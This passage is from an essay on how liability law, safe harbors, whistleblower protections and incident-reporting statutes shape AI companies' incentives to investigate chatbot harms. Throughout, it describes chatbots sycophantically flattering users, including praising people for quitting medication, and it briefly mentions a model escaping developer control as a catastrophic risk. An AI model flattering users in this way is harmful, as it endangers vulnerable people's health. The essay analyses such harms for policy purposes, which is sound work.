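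Lawsuits haven't stopped disclosure altogether. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published estimates of how many users showed signs of crisis. The estimates coincided with a safety update that OpenAI wanted to publicize, so they are weak evidence about whether it would publish a study that contained no good news.

### Why liability alone may not be enough

Ramakrishnan argues that the incentive not to investigate is especially dangerous in AI. Regulators can demand information or tests from makers of cars and chemicals. AI developers face much weaker requirements, yet society depends on them to find risks because they have most of the expertise and the most advanced models. Any evidence of harm that a developer finds may help plaintiffs prove causation and what managers knew.

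Strict liability would solve only part of the problem, because evidence that managers knew of a danger could still lead to punitive damages. Evidence of causation would also be more damaging to the company, because a plaintiff who proved causation would be more likely to win.

Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a company deciding whether to let anyone download its model. If criminals use a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may be unable to prove which model was responsible, whereas the company may have a log if the criminals use its own service. This gives the company a reason to allow downloads, even though that is more dangerous. But under negligence, it must also worry that a jury will find that choice careless.

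A chatbot company could similarly make causation harder to prove by deleting conversations sooner. But deletion also protects users' privacy, so a short retention period alone would not show that the company was avoiding evidence.

Two features of ordinary litigation weaken the incentive to avoid looking for harm. Constructive knowledge makes it risky to skip a well-known test, and discovery can expose results that a company has kept private. The public knows about Project Mercury because lawyers obtained Meta's documents through discovery. Ramakrishnan also cites research finding that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls.

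However, discovery can't produce the results of a study that nobody ran. A plaintiff can rely on constructive knowledge instead when experts agree on what the company should have tested, as they increasingly do for sycophancy. This is much harder when the harm is new. For example, before anyone had described delusions that build over months of conversation, a plaintiff would have struggled to say which test a reasonable company would have run. Liability therefore encourages companies to check for known problems more than to discover new ones.

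### A duty to test

Legislators could require companies to test for sycophancy. Unlike a negligence claim, the requirement would apply before anyone was hurt. A company might run only the required test, so the law would also need a way to update the list of tests.

Ramakrishnan suggests a more flexible option, in which a developer that loses a lawsuit would pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm. Suppose users in the earlier example recover only 20% of what they should, so not testing costs the company 3 on average. Doubling the damages for companies that failed to look would raise that to 6, the same as testing and fixing, and any larger increase would make testing cheaper.

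Ramakrishnan also proposes extra damages for developers that did not hire competent independent evaluators. Either penalty could cover sycophancy as well as catastrophic risk. Ramakrishnan still doubts that such changes would fully offset the incentive to avoid evidence. The paper concludes that the law should require investigation in advance and give independent parties the power to check it.

### Protecting repairs and investigations

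Federal Rule of Evidence 407 generally bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove a defect, partly so that companies don't delay repairs. The rule applies to any type of harm, so it covers changes that make a chatbot less sycophantic.

The rule against using later repairs to prove negligence does little to encourage investigation. Federal courts have often held that it covers a repair but not the study that led to it. If a company studied why its chatbot praised the man on the blood thinner and then retrained the model, he might be unable to use the retraining to prove negligence, but he could probably use the study.

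The rule also protects a company only against claims for injuries that happened before the repair. This matters for a chatbot, which a company may update many times a year, because a repair made after one user's injury may come before another's.

A safe harbor, which shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets certain conditions, could protect the investigation too. A 2005 federal law does this for hospitals by keeping certain analyses of medical errors out of court while leaving patients' ordinary medical records available. The equivalent for chatbots would protect a company's study of harmful conversations but let injured users obtain the conversations themselves.

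Such a rule could easily protect too much. If it covered the tester's warning, the man could not prove that the manager had read it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by ending the protection if the company failed to fix or disclose the danger within a set time.

Texas already has a narrower safe harbor. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through its own testing. But the act's ban on encouraging self-harm covers only systems that a company intentionally aims at that result. Flattery that a company merely tolerates is usually outside the ban, so the defense gives companies little extra reason to test for it. The act also doesn't protect them from private negligence suits.

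### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal, as Savage did, that a company refused to investigate. Such disclosures are valuable because a refusal leaves no study for plaintiffs to find, and proof of why managers refused might establish willful blindness.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, protects certain safety staff who report a violation of that law or a danger from catastrophic risk. A tester who complained that a chatbot praised people for quitting their medicine would probably fall outside that protection. California's general whistleblower statute might help instead, because it protects employees who tell a supervisor or the government about what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The tester would need to reasonably believe that releasing the chatbot was illegal, for example as an unfair practice, not just unwise.

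### Incident reports and audits

Several new laws require AI companies to tell governments about dangers, but most concern disasters.

| Law | What it requires | Does it cover sycophancy that injures one user? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | No, it concerns catastrophic risk |
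| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | No, it has a similar focus |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Probably not |
| California's SB 243, with reports from July 2027 | Companion chatbot companies must report how often they referred users to crisis services | Only indirectly |
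| The EU's AI Act | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents | Potentially, since one death or serious injury to health can count |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping its developer's control. An update that made a model flatter users and contributed to 60 suicides, each in a separate conversation, would almost certainly not qualify.

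The European duty is broader, but it still depends on a company connecting an injury to its model. If a user dies by suicide and nobody at the company examines their conversations, the company may have nothing to report. A strict reporting duty could give the company another reason not to investigate, unless regulators also penalized it for failing to do so.

Independent audits are more promising because the company doesn't have sole control over whether anyone looks for harm. Illinois could extend its audits to sycophancy fairly cheaply by asking auditors to run published tests and check whether the company had studied harm to users. Auditors would need access to internal records to check for such studies, and protection from losing their contracts if they reported bad news.
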